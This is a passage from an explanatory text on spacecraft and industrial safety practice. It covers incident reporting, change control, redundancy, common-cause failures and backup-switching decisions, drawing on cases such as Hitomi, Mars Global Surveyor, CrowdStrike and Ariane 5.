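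The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct. It also doesn't cover a severe disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional care, if this causes foreseeable harm or seriously compromises safety. Somebody therefore has to judge how bad a mistake was, and a person deciding whether to report can't be sure how others will judge it. Each organisation has to adopt its own just culture rules after consulting staff representatives, and each country must name a body to which staff can complain. These requirements should reduce the uncertainty but can't remove it.

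European staff who report get protection against their employers that NASA's system doesn't offer. American pilots who report get the penalty waived even when the FAA has independent evidence, so they have a clearer reason than European pilots do to report a small mistake that radar has already recorded.

### What a rising count means

NASA's system has received more than two million reports since 1976, including roughly 100,000 a year recently. As with spacecraft anomaly reports, a rising count may only mean that people have become more willing to report.

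Suppose pilots make 1,000 runway errors in one year and report 20 per cent of them, or 200. The next year they make 800 errors but trust the reporting system more and report 40 per cent, or 320. Reports have risen by 60 per cent while errors have fallen by 20 per cent. NASA treats its report counts as a lower limit on the number of events that occurred.

To tell whether safety has changed, an analyst needs data that doesn't depend on voluntary reports, such as accident records, radar tracks or flight recorder data. Voluntary reports are better for explaining why something happened. For example, a radar track can show that an aircraft crossed the wrong runway, but the pilot can explain that two signs looked alike.

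Somebody also has to act on the information. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, then reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft there had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Before the collision, the Federal Aviation Administration had data showing the danger.

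### The case against independence

People outside a project know less about it than those who do the work, because they see fewer tests, miss informal conversations and may depend on project staff to tell them where to look. The advisory panel's early praise for the Starliner meetings suggests how much an observer can miss. An independent office can also end up collecting engineers' written objections while other people make the decisions.

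Distance also helps, because a checker who serves many projects can see what they have in common. Leitner's *Some not-so-intuitive lessons from key on-orbit failures and anomalies since 2005* gives an example from Landsat 8, an Earth-observing satellite. About ten months after launch, a current in one of its instruments began to grow. A review board couldn't confirm the cause. The operators switched to the spare electronics, and about five months later those showed an abnormal current too.

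Goddard's safety staff were reviewing this history before the next instrument of the same design. They were also testing capacitors for an unrelated space station project and noticed that the currents in the two cases looked alike. They had spare circuit boards taken out of storage and switched on, and thermal cameras traced the leakage to two ceramic capacitors. About half of the unused capacitors from the same batch had internal layers that were separating. Operators of a solar observatory had lost part of an instrument to this problem in 2014 and recorded it as a random failure. Leitner counts six spacecraft that failed or suffered serious anomalies because of this manufacturing flaw.

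No single project was well placed to find that pattern. But finding it also depended on close contact with the work, because the safety staff had boards to test and a parts engineer who remembered a conversation about the solar observatory. Leitner warns that problems can recur when links are weak between operators and the engineers who built and tested the equipment.

The concern that separate safety checks dilute responsibility is harder to answer. A manager who knows that a safety office will check a decision may check it less carefully, while the safety office may assume that the manager has already checked it. Many nuclear engineers hold that the people who run the work, at every level, must be responsible for its safety. NASA's rules try to prevent dilution by stating that a technical authority does not reduce the project manager's responsibility for safety. That statement may not change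 how people behave, especially when they can defend a decision afterwards by pointing to the checker's signature.

The US Navy, which the Columbia board held up as a model, divides authority more clearly. For the parts that keep a submarine watertight and let it surface, the technical authority decides which options are acceptable, and the programme manager chooses among those on cost and schedule. A separate safety office checks that both have followed the rules. The Navy introduced its submarine safety programme after the USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, and it has not lost a submarine certified under the programme since. It also improved its designs, materials and training over those decades, so the division of authority doesn't fully explain this record.

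## Testing a change before it is made

A badly applied repair can do more harm than the original fault. The invented Earth-observing satellite, for example, has lost a reaction wheel and now relies on its spare. The failed wheel's motor had drawn more current each week before the wheel stopped, so the engineers want fault protection to shut down a wheel when its current reaches 1.5 amperes instead of 2. This changes only one number in the onboard computer's memory.

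### The path of a change

An engineer first writes a request that states the change and the reason for it. Other engineers then look for everything else that depends on the number. They find that healthy motors draw 1.7 amperes during fast turns, so the proposed limit would shut down good wheels, and they settle on 1.8. After specialists have reviewed the plan, the engineers try it on a testbed, the console team rehearses it and a manager approves it. A second person checks the command before the controller uploads it. The satellite then sends back the contents of its memory, which the team compares with the upload before activating the new limit. The team also keeps a command ready to restore the old limit.

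| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A change nobody needs | A wrong diagnosis behind the request |
| Impact analysis | Other functions that use the same setting | A dependence nobody recorded |
| Review | Faulty reasoning | An assumption the reviewers share |
| Test | Unexpected behaviour | Conditions the testbed doesn't reproduce |
| Rehearsal | Steps that are too slow or confusing | Errors in the change that the simulator doesn't show |
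| Approval | A risk not worth taking, or missing evidence | Errors in the evidence |
| Second person's check | Typing errors, the wrong file, the wrong satellite | An error in the document both people work from |
| Upload | Data garbled in transmission | A mistake transmitted perfectly |
| Read-back | Memory that differs from the plan | Damage outside the part the team reads |
| Activation | Immediate misbehaviour | Trouble in a mode the satellite rarely enters |
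| Way back | Harm the team notices in time | Physical damage, or a fault that cuts off contact |

Childers covers most of these steps and adjusts them to the risk. The lead on shift may approve a routine sequence, while a new contingency sequence may need approval from both the anomaly review board and a configuration control board. He also wants the plan to include a way to return to the starting configuration where possible, and a review of the results afterwards.

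### Matching the testbed to the satellite

A test predicts a satellite's behavior well only if the testbed starts in the same condition as the satellite. Childers's list of starting conditions includes the version of the flight software, which fault protections are on, the payload's settings and the status of systems such as power and propulsion.

The testbed also has to reproduce the spacecraft's failed parts. On the example satellite, fault protection responds to a high motor current by stopping the wheel and starting the spare. A testbed with four healthy wheels would switch to the spare and keep pointing correctly, so the change would pass. In orbit, one wheel has already failed and the spare is in use, so stopping another would leave two, too few to point the satellite. For the same reason, a simulation of SOHO's recovery with Gyro A spinning would have given false reassurance.

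Test equipment can also hide a fault by compensating for it. The Aerospace Corporation describes an instrument whose power supply malfunctioned in space. Engineers had missed the problem on the ground because the test set supplied backup power. A meter on the test set would have shown that the instrument was drawing current from the set.

No testbed matches its satellite perfectly, especially after years of failures and workarounds. Childers advises teams to write down what their testbed can't reproduce and have experts review those parts of the change. They should also test what happens if a step goes wrong, and run automated sequences with the same automation they will use in flight. Even a crude simulator can show whether the satellite would accept a command.

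### The second person's check

Childers wants at least two knowledgeable people to verify all but the most routine commands. In one of his cases, verification failed while a commercial satellite was raising its orbit. The attitude control specialist decided that the satellite needed an unplanned thruster firing, so the team built the command by hand and had the specialist check it before the upload. The specialist missed that somebody had typed the letter O instead of a zero.

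Two thrusters fired for much longer than planned and the satellite began to tumble. Safe mode steadied it, but one solar wing no longer pointed at the Sun, probably because the violent motion had broken the wing's joint. The team could have caught the typing error by running the command through its compiler, which turns typed commands into the form the satellite reads and is much better than people at telling an O from a zero.

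A second check also catches fewer errors if the checker trusts the person whose work is being checked. Suppose an operator makes an error in one command in 1,000. If the checker works independently and misses one error in ten, about one command in 10,000 would still be wrong after the check. If the checker only skims a trusted colleague's work and misses half the errors, that would rise to one in 2,000.

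A check of a command has to cover its destination as well as its text. On Childers's anonymous Mission Z, an operator used the wrong console and commanded the wrong satellite, and even a perfect check of the text might have found nothing to correct. Each satellite could be given an identifier so that it rejects commands meant for others, but that would not necessarily help, because a console set up for the wrong satellite may attach that satellite's identifier automatically. A better safeguard is for the written procedure to name the satellite and for the software to refuse the command if the console is set up for a different one.

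For automated sequences, nobody can check each command as it goes out. Childers suggests requiring two people to start the sequence instead.

After mistakes on four missions, including Mars Global Surveyor, JPL reviewed its whole process for sending commands. According to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2005), the nine recommendations that followed reduced the rate of command errors on later missions. One of the two most important recommendations was to give every command a unique, clear identifier. Mars Global Surveyor was already in flight, and NASA lost it in 2006 after another command error.

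### Mars Global Surveyor

Mars Global Surveyor, which operated for ten years, had two redundant control systems that were supposed to hold identical settings. One setting determined where the main antenna pointed in contingency mode, the spacecraft's version of safe mode. In September 2005, operators updated this setting on the two systems at different times and entered it with slightly different precision. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the preliminary report of an internal review board, calls the difference "numerically inconsequential".

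A full readout of the memory later revealed the mismatch. In June 2006 the team sent a correction to the wrong memory addresses. It overwrote two unrelated pieces of data, which removed the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the antenna's pointing direction for contingency mode.

The damage did not show until 2 November, five months later, when a command to turn the panels away from the Sun drove one of them against its mechanical stop. Fault protection classified the panel as stuck and put the spacecraft into contingency mode, in an orientation that exposed a battery to direct sunlight. The battery overheated, and the software wrongly treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and ended charging early. The other battery could not carry the full load, and both probably ran down within 12 hours. The corrupted setting had also pointed the antenna away from Earth, so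 the operators could not see or correct the problem.

The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch the errors. They lacked an effective check of where the data had gone. The team needed to compare the whole memory with a record of what each location should contain. Reading back only the addresses in the command would not have been enough, because those addresses were wrong but would have held the expected number. The team had five months to make the full comparison, and a full readout had already exposed the much smaller mismatch.

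NASA's board also wanted periodic reviews of the spacecraft's control settings. Budgets and staff had shrunk as the mission went on. The board found no direct evidence that this had caused the loss, but judged that such cuts can increase risk.

### Hitomi

The Japanese space agency JAXA launched the Hitomi X-ray observatory on 17 February 2016. It cost $273 million, according to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?*. In orbit, the satellite extended a long structure with an instrument at its tip. This changed how its mass was distributed, and therefore how long its thrusters had to fire to turn it.

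JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) describes the error in the new thruster settings. On 25 February, JAXA and a company supporting the operations decided to adjust the settings to match the thrusters' actual performance. The operating plan did not include this task, and nobody had rehearsed it. An operator at the company calculated 24 numbers in one program and typed them into another. The second program required positive numbers but did not reject negative ones. The operator had used both programs before but was new to this task, did not know to remove the minus signs, and had no manual. The operator entered six of the numbers with the wrong sign.

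JAXA gives a simplified example. Suppose the satellite needs to turn in the negative direction around one axis, for which thrusters 2 and 4 should fire for 100 seconds and thrusters 1 and 3 not at all. With the wrong signs, the computer calculates minus 100 seconds for thrusters 2 and 4. To save fuel, it then subtracts the smallest of the four times from all of them. Subtracting minus 100 is the same as adding 100, so thrusters 2 and 4 fire for zero seconds and thrusters 1 and 3 for 100. The satellite turns the opposite way, which speeds up any spin the thrusters were meant to stop.

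Nobody tested the new thruster settings on the simulator before they were uploaded. The operator had asked a colleague to run the simulation but did not make clear that the settings needed verifying. JAXA then ordered the upload without confirming that anyone had checked them, so the approval step failed as well. Having a second person compare the two lists of numbers would not have helped, because the operator had copied them correctly. When JAXA simulated the settings after the loss, the simulated satellite spun faster and faster.

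The team uploaded the settings on 28 February, and they did no harm for almost four weeks. On 26 March, after a problem with a star tracker, the control software wrongly calculated that the satellite was rotating. The reaction wheels turned to counter that rotation, which set the satellite spinning. As the wheels approached their limit, Hitomi switched to a safe mode that used its thrusters. It was out of contact by then, but according to JAXA's reconstruction, the thrusters made it spin faster until the solar panels broke off.

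Under JAXA's new rule, operators should normally change attitude control settings in orbit only to values verified before launch. They must test any other values on a simulator or something comparable before sending them.

Both spacecraft had a mistake in settings that they used only in an emergency, so weeks of normal operation did not test them. To test a change to such settings, a team has to force the simulated spacecraft into the emergency mode and check whether it recovers.

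### Changes to nuclear and chemical plants

Operators of a spacecraft usually approve their own changes. A US nuclear plant has to decide first whether it needs the regulator's permission. Under section 50.59 of 10 CFR, a company may change a plant from the description in its safety analysis without prior approval if the change leaves the technical specifications in its licence alone and does none of the following:

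- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident already analysed
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction of equipment important to safety
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material
- depart from the calculation methods used in the safety analysis.

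If any of these applies, the company must obtain a licence amendment first. Otherwise it keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years. The test is whether a change goes beyond what the regulator has already reviewed, so even a change that makes the plant safer overall can need approval.

The company answers these questions itself, and it can get them wrong. The owner of the San Onofre plant in California installed redesigned steam generators in 2010 and 2011 after judging that most of the redesign didn't need prior approval. In January 2012 a tube leaked, inspectors found unexpected wear on thousands of others, and the plant never restarted. The manufacturer's computer model had underestimated the speed of the steam. An NRC review might also have missed that error, but it would have given somebody outside the project a chance to find it.

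Chemical plants use a procedure called management of change. The US rule on highly hazardous chemicals requires it for every change except a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve that meets the old one's specification. Before making a change, the company must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The company must also train the affected workers before restarting the equipment.

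Skipping these questions can lead to disaster, as it did in 1974 at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England. Workers removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor, and nobody properly calculated the forces on the pipe. The pipe failed about two months later, and the explosion killed 28 people.

Both rules depend heavily on how a change is first classified. If someone wrongly classifies it as minor or as a replacement in kind, the change skips the checks that might have exposed the mistake.

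### CrowdStrike and staged release

A software company with millions of customers can install a change on a few machines and watch them before installing it on the rest. CrowdStrike, a security company, did not do this with an update for Windows computers on 19 July 2024. The update crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, and disrupted hospitals and airlines.

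The update contained rules for recognising attacks, which CrowdStrike treated as data, not program code. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that such updates had not gone through the same internal tests and reviews as software updates. But bad data can crash a program just as badly as bad code can.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the error got through. The definition for this type of rule listed 21 inputs, while the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to look it up. When one of the new rules required a specific value, the program tried to read a 21st input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

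Several checks failed to detect that the 21st input was missing. All 12 automated test cases accepted any value for that input, and the software that validated new rules assumed that all 21 inputs would be there. CrowdStrike had tested the new rules less thoroughly because earlier rules of the same type had passed a stress test and worked in the first few releases to customers.

CrowdStrike has since started releasing new rules in stages, first to a small test group, known as a canary, and then to successively larger groups. It waits between stages to study the telemetry, and restores the previous version if a problem appears. Customers also have more control over when and where they receive updates. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 per cent of the machines that crashed, it would have affected about 85,000 and probably seen the problem quickly. A security company can't wait long, because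 attackers may already be using the technique the new rules are meant to detect, but even a short pause would have greatly reduced the damage.

Staged release is less effective against rare faults. If an update crashes one computer in 10,000, a first group of 1,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one that crashes. A group of 30,000 would have about a 95 per cent chance. Waiting also fails to reveal a fault that depends on an event that doesn't occur during the wait. A one-week trial would have passed the faulty settings on both Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi. The same limits apply to staged changes to AI models.

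A rollback also has to work on a system that the change has broken. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then many computers were repeatedly crashing and restarting, so they couldn't simply download the correction. People had to repair them by hand, which nobody can do on a spacecraft. The number of copies of CrowdStrike's Windows software online did not return to about 99 per cent of its earlier level until 29 July.

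An operator with a single satellite can't release a change in stages, but can sometimes load it into one of two redundant computers first. The computers then differ for a while, so the team has to record the difference and remove it later. The command that led to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor was meant to remove such a difference.

### Changes that cannot wait

When a spacecraft is in danger, the full process may take too long to save it, so Childers's procedure lets the response team act first and has the review board examine the changes afterwards. If a decision is urgent but the spacecraft is safe, the board's chair can consult the voting members individually instead of calling a meeting.

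US nuclear operators have a similar exception in section 50.54 of 10 CFR. They may depart from the plant's licence when they must act immediately to protect the public and see no adequate action that the licence allows. At least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure first, so the decision can be made by someone on shift. If the departure breaches the technical specifications, the plant must tell the NRC as soon as practical and within an hour.

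Some steps are so quick that operators should hardly ever skip them. Running the mistyped thruster command through a compiler would have taken little time, as would checking which satellite a console controls. Skipping a rehearsal or a long simulation is easier to justify. The team also needs to be sure that the deadline is real, because SOHO's operators took shortcuts when they had time to spare.

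After the emergency, somebody has to do the work the team postponed. The review board should see what the team changed and why, and engineers should test the new configuration properly, including its effect on safe mode. They must also update the testbed, the procedures and the record of what is on board, or they will plan the next change from an inaccurate description of the satellite. If the emergency change was meant to be temporary, it needs a deadline for removing it or approving it permanently.

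### Whether to make the change at all

Leaving a known fault alone can be safer than repairing it. Suppose a repair has one chance in 500 of ending the mission. If the fault has one chance in 50 of ending the mission when left alone, the operators should make the repair. If the fault has only one chance in 10,000, the repair is 20 times as dangerous as the fault.

These probabilities are usually rough guesses, but Mars Global Surveyor's mismatch clearly belonged to the second kind. Two settings differed by too little to matter in practice, and correcting them meant writing directly to the spacecraft's memory. NASA's board accepted that the mismatch warranted a correction, arguably with reason, because small known differences make it harder to notice a new one. But the team could have recorded the difference and removed it at the next necessary update.

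Hitomi's operators left a fault uncorrected for too long. The star trackers had malfunctioned 19 times before the day of the loss. Some of their settings were still at default values, and JAXA planned to adjust them in orbit after 26 March. Meanwhile, JAXA kept turning the satellite towards new targets, sometimes so late in a radio pass that nobody could check the result.

Adjusting the star trackers in a hurry might have caused new problems. But JAXA could have limited the risk without changing any settings, by postponing the test observations or by turning the satellite only when it would stay in contact long enough for the team to confirm that it had stopped turning.

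## Switch to the backup or find the fault

A hypothetical communications satellite relays television through one of two identical transmitters. Transmitter A fails. The rest of the satellite works normally, and transmitter B has been off since launch. The controllers could turn on B and restore the broadcast within minutes, or leave it off until engineers know why A failed.

Switching to the backup leaves no spare. It may also erase evidence of the fault, for instance if powering down A clears the memory that holds its final readings. Switching also exposes B to whatever disabled A. If a surge in the power supply burned out the first transmitter, the same supply may burn out the second.

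Finding the fault before switching to the backup prolongs the outage, and troubleshooting can destroy a damaged unit that still had some use left. Childers lists a short outage and protection from further damage among the aims of recovery, but an operator can't always achieve both.

ESA's teams stabilise the spacecraft and isolate the cause of a failure before they decide whether to switch to the backup. For fast faults, though, the designers have already made that decision, because onboard fault protection often switches units before anyone on the ground knows of the failure.

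### What a second transmitter buys

Suppose each of two transmitters has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given month. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same month is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

Some causes disable both, however. Reliability engineers use β (beta) for the share of a unit's failures that come from such common causes. A shared cause then takes out the pair with probability βQ. The transmitters can also fail separately, each with probability (1 − β)Q, so

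chance of losing both ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If β is 0.05, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is about 0.0000009. The total is roughly one in 20,000, about fifty times the independent estimate, and nearly all of it comes from shared causes.

A third identical transmitter would therefore barely help. In this simple model, a shared cause disables all three, so the chance of losing every transmitter falls by less than 2 per cent. Halving β instead, perhaps by buying the second transmitter from another manufacturer, would cut the risk almost in half. Nuclear engineers look for coupling factors, the things that redundant units have in common, such as a design, a room or a maintenance crew. NRC guidance refers them to methods for finding and defending against these factors.

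Before transmitter A failed, transmitter B had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing within the month. Now the chance is about 1 in 20, because 5 per cent of the causes that could have stopped A would also stop B.

That 5 per cent is an average over all kinds of failure, and what the team knows about a particular failure can change the estimate considerably. The figure is probably low for a random defect in one part, but close to 100 per cent for a design error in software that both units run, as the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket showed in June 1996.

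Ariane 5 carried two identical units for measuring its motion, a main one and a backup. Both ran software from Ariane 4 that converted a value related to horizontal speed into a number format with a maximum of 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds into the flight the value exceeded that maximum and the backup unit shut down. The main unit failed in the same way less than a tenth of a second later and sent diagnostic data to the flight computer. The computer treated this data as real measurements and swung the engine nozzles fully to one side, and the rocket broke up.

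The designers had planned for random hardware failures, and an identical spare is a good defence against those. It was useless against this error, and better switching would not have helped. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

If identical programs fail together, an obvious remedy is N-version programming. N teams each write a program separately from the same specification, all the programs run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes.

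In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program to judge from radar reflections whether a simplified missile defence system should launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests, with a different set for each student.

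They then ran every program on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million. The students' programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the tests.

But on 1,255 tests, more than one of the 27 programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

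Their tables also allow a rough estimate of β. The average program failed on about 700 of the million tests, and the average pair failed together on 13, so a program shared just under 2 per cent of its failures with any given other program. That is 36 times what would be expected if the programs failed independently.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together on 325 tests, so working far apart did not prevent shared failures. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. When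 asked which parts of the task were hardest, the students gave very similar answers.

Extra versions would still have helped. From the same tables, a majority vote among three programs picked at random would have gone wrong on about 37 tests in a million, if every test on which at least two failed counts as wrong. That is about 19 times better than the average single program. Independent failures would have made it more than 600 times better, so an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience.

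The other objection to the method has been its cost. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started experimenting with many programs written to one specification. Programs from a single model may well share more mistakes than the 27 students' programs did, so the experimenters should count joint failures rather than assume they are rare.

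Comparing two versions can also reveal a fault without showing which version is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that respond by stopping normal operation. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed for too long, the system disconnected and the pilots had to use backup procedures. On the railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if the outputs of two programs differed. SOHO's team instead guessed incorrectly which of two gyroscopes with conflicting readings was faulty.

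### When the spare is a person

People who back each other up can also fail together, and having a partner may be part of the reason. In 2004, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument about guards at nuclear sites. Each guard may slacken because others are on duty, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. An extra guard is also one more person who could help a thief from the inside. Sagan did not oppose redundancy in general, but he thought planners who added guards without considering these effects could make a site less secure.

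Adding a second engineer can help little, or even make things worse, if each relaxes because of the other. Suppose one engineer, working alone, misses 10 per cent of wrong diagnoses. Two who are equally careful and work independently would both miss only 1 per cent. If each relaxes and misses 30 per cent, the pair misses 9 per cent, which is barely better than one careful engineer. If each misses 35 per cent, the pair misses about 12 per cent, which is worse.

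One reply is that adding a second person does more harm than good only if both people become much less careful. In this example, each would have to miss more than three times as many errors as before. If they relax less than that, the second person still helps, but not as much.

In the 1980s, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied US aircraft carriers and found that crew members constantly watched and listened to one another's work, and that even the most junior sailor on deck could stop flight operations. Overlapping duties seemed to make these crews more alert. But the researchers had chosen organisations with good safety records, so their findings show that overlapping duties can work well, but not how often they do.

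Both sides can be right, because the result depends on how the second engineer works. If asked "transmitter A's power supply has failed, do you agree?", the engineer can easily say yes. An engineer who gets the raw telemetry and no theory has to reach a separate conclusion, which takes an hour or two but makes a shared mistake less likely.

### Whether the spare still works

Nobody knows whether the hypothetical satellite's transmitter B will start after years in the cold, but spares sometimes work well after long disuse. According to NASA JPL's *Record Set for Most Distant Spacecraft Maintenance*, the team flying Voyager 1, launched in 1977, turned on a backup Sun sensor and star tracker that had gone unused for 25 years, and both worked like new.

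Operators can check that a spare works by testing it regularly, but it may be unavailable during the test. A nuclear plant's emergency pump, for example, stands idle for most of its life but has to start when needed. Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which the idle pump fails, T the time between tests and τ (tau) the time each test keeps the pump out of service.

A failure can happen at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. Hidden failures therefore make the pump unavailable for a fraction λT/2 of the time. Testing takes up another τ/T. The total is

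unavailability ≈ λT/2 + τ/T

Longer intervals increase the first term and shrink the second. Setting the derivative, λ/2 − τ/T², to zero gives the best interval:

T = √(2τ/λ)

If the pump fails once in 10,000 hours on average (λ = 0.0001 per hour) and each test takes two hours, the best interval is 200 hours, or a little over eight days.

| Time between tests | Lost to hidden failures | Lost to testing | Total |
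|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 0.25% | 4% | 4.25% |
| 200 hours | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 800 hours | 4% | 0.25% | 4.25% |

The interval doesn't need to be exact, which is useful because operators seldom know λ precisely. At 100 or 400 hours, the total is still only 2.5 per cent.

The formula assumes that a test finds every failure and doesn't affect the pump's condition. In the 2011 edition of a guide to plants' operating limits, NRC staff warn that routine tests miss some failures and can cause wear or disrupt the running plant, and that somebody may fail to restore the equipment afterward. If one test in 100 leaves the pump disabled until the next test, its unavailability rises by another percentage point, regardless of the test interval.

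Such a mistake can also defeat redundancy. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, two closed valves blocked the emergency water supply to both steam generators. Workers had probably left them shut after a test two days earlier, and operators didn't notice until eight minutes into the accident.

Staggering tests on redundant units also reveals shared faults sooner. If operators test two pumps together every 200 hours, a fault that disables both stays hidden for 100 hours on average. Testing the pumps alternately, 100 hours apart, cuts that to 50 hours and makes it less likely that one tired worker will repeat the same mistake on both.

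A satellite operator would use the formula with more caution. A plant can repair a pump that fails its test, but turning on an old transmitter may damage it, and if it is already broken, nobody can fix it. Testing still has some value, because a team that knows its spare has failed will treat the working unit differently.

### How long to run without a spare

While one of two safety units is out for repair, a second failure can leave a nuclear plant with none. US plants therefore have a time limit for each such outage, which the NRC calls a completion time. Common limits are 8, 12, 24 or 72 hours and 7 or 14 days. If the repair takes longer, the plant usually has to shut down.

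A company that wants a longer time has to calculate how much risk the outage adds. The NRC sets out the method in Regulatory Guide 1.177, whose current edition appeared with NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021). The 2011 edition defines the main quantity as

added risk = (rate of core damage with the unit out − normal rate) × time out

Core damage means severe overheating of the reactor's fuel. The company compares the result with a limit in the guide and does a second calculation for accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material early.

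Suppose a plant normally has a core damage rate of 2 in 100,000 per year, which rises to 7 in 100,000 when one emergency generator is out. The outage adds 5 in 100,000 per year, which comes to slightly less than one in a million over seven days and slightly less than two in a million over fourteen. If the limit were one in a million, the company could justify running without the generator for seven days but not fourteen.

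The reason for the outage also affects the risk. If a generator failed to start, the other may have the same fault, as with the dead transmitter and its twin. Taking a healthy generator out for planned maintenance raises no such doubt. The 2011 guide tells companies to account for this difference. Standard US operating limits go further. A plant with a failed emergency diesel generator can keep running, but its operators typically have 24 hours either to establish that the remaining generator doesn't share the fault or to start that generator as a test.

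Companies can reduce the added risk by testing the remaining unit before they take the first one out, postponing other maintenance, and avoiding days when bad weather might cut the plant's outside power. The guide doesn't allow a company to rely on the calculation alone, because the calculation can't include kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

Shutting down a reactor also carries risk, because it still needs cooling afterwards. If the broken unit belongs to a system that provides this cooling, finishing the repair with the reactor running may be safer. The NRC suggests that companies compare the risks of both options when the calculated risk is close to the limit.

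### A rule for choosing

The operators of the invented satellite can make a similar comparison. Let p be the chance that whatever disabled transmitter A would also destroy transmitter B, L the loss if that happened, and C the cost of staying off the air while engineers investigate. They should diagnose first if

p × L > C

Suppose the satellite is worth $300 million while it can transmit and nothing once it can't. A five-day investigation costs $1 million in lost income. With p at 5 per cent, switching immediately carries an expected loss of $15 million and saves $1 million, so the operators should wait. They should switch at once only if they can get p below one in 300.

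| Case | p | L | p × L | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, ordinary contracts | 5% | $300 million | $15 million | $1 million | Diagnose |
| Satellite, main customer about to cancel | 5% | $300 million | $15 million | $40 million | Switch |
| Replaceable computer on the ground | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 | $50,000 | Switch |

The last line fits ESA's practice of letting an Integral controller switch to the spare ground system without asking anyone, since there is little reason to protect a spare that someone can replace within a week or so.

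This simple version of the rule makes several assumptions:

- The satellite is safe while it waits.
- The investigation will find a shared cause if there is one, and the team can then protect the backup.
- The investigation does no harm.
- If the cause is shared, switching destroys the backup before anyone can turn it off.

If the satellite is in danger, waiting risks losing it, and that risk can outweigh everything else. Integral's battery was draining when its rescuers activated the spare wheel, so spending a week studying the first wheel would have made no sense.

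The second and third assumptions are easy to relax. Let d be the chance that the investigation finds a shared cause in time, and h the chance that it does damage as bad as losing the backup. The team should then diagnose first if

d × p × L > C + h × L

With an even chance of success and one chance in 100 of such damage, the investigation saves the satellite's owners $7.5 million on average and costs them $4 million, so it is still worthwhile. If the chance of damage is three in 100, the cost rises to $10 million and they should switch to the backup. Reading stored telemetry and restarting a damaged unit therefore need separate decisions, even though engineers may call both troubleshooting. Reading the telemetry carries almost no risk and often takes minutes.

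The fourth assumption is often too pessimistic. On Landsat 8, the backup electronics ran for about five months before they developed the same abnormal current as the first set. If a shared fault acts that slowly, operators can restore service on the backup and use the time to look for the cause.

The hardest number to estimate is p. Few operators have seen enough failures of one type of unit to calculate it, and someone who wants to switch can always choose a low figure. The team can still calculate C/L and ask whether anyone would defend a p below that. In the first case, someone would have to argue, before knowing the cause, that the chance of it being shared was less than one in 300.

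### Four failures

On Mission Y, the operators switched to a spare receiver without knowing that a mistaken command had caused the trouble. A bad command is a typical shared cause, because the spare can receive the same one. Comparing the time of the failure with the list of recent commands would have taken very little effort. If losing the receiver endangered contact with the satellite, the switch may still have been right, but the team needed to keep looking for the cause afterwards. If the command had left the first receiver undamaged, the operators may also have flown for years believing that a working spare was broken.

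According to Childers, the restart on Mission X made the failing wheel fail completely, and the engineers then used contingency procedures to fly without it. If those procedures would have worked just as well before the restart, the team could have stopped using the wheel and studied its telemetry with little loss of service. In that case, C was small and h was the main concern. The team didn't coordinate with other programmes, so any that used the same type of wheel would have missed a warning.

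The space station's Cooling Loop A was a harder case, because running the pump and leaving it off could both do damage. Parisi, McTigue and colleagues reconstruct the event in *Extreme Problem Solving II*. On 11 December 2013, the pump shut itself down because the fluid in the loop had become too cold, which put about half the station's equipment at risk of overheating. Within minutes, controllers in Houston started the procedure to recover the pump, while other teams decided which equipment to move to contingency cooling and which to turn off.

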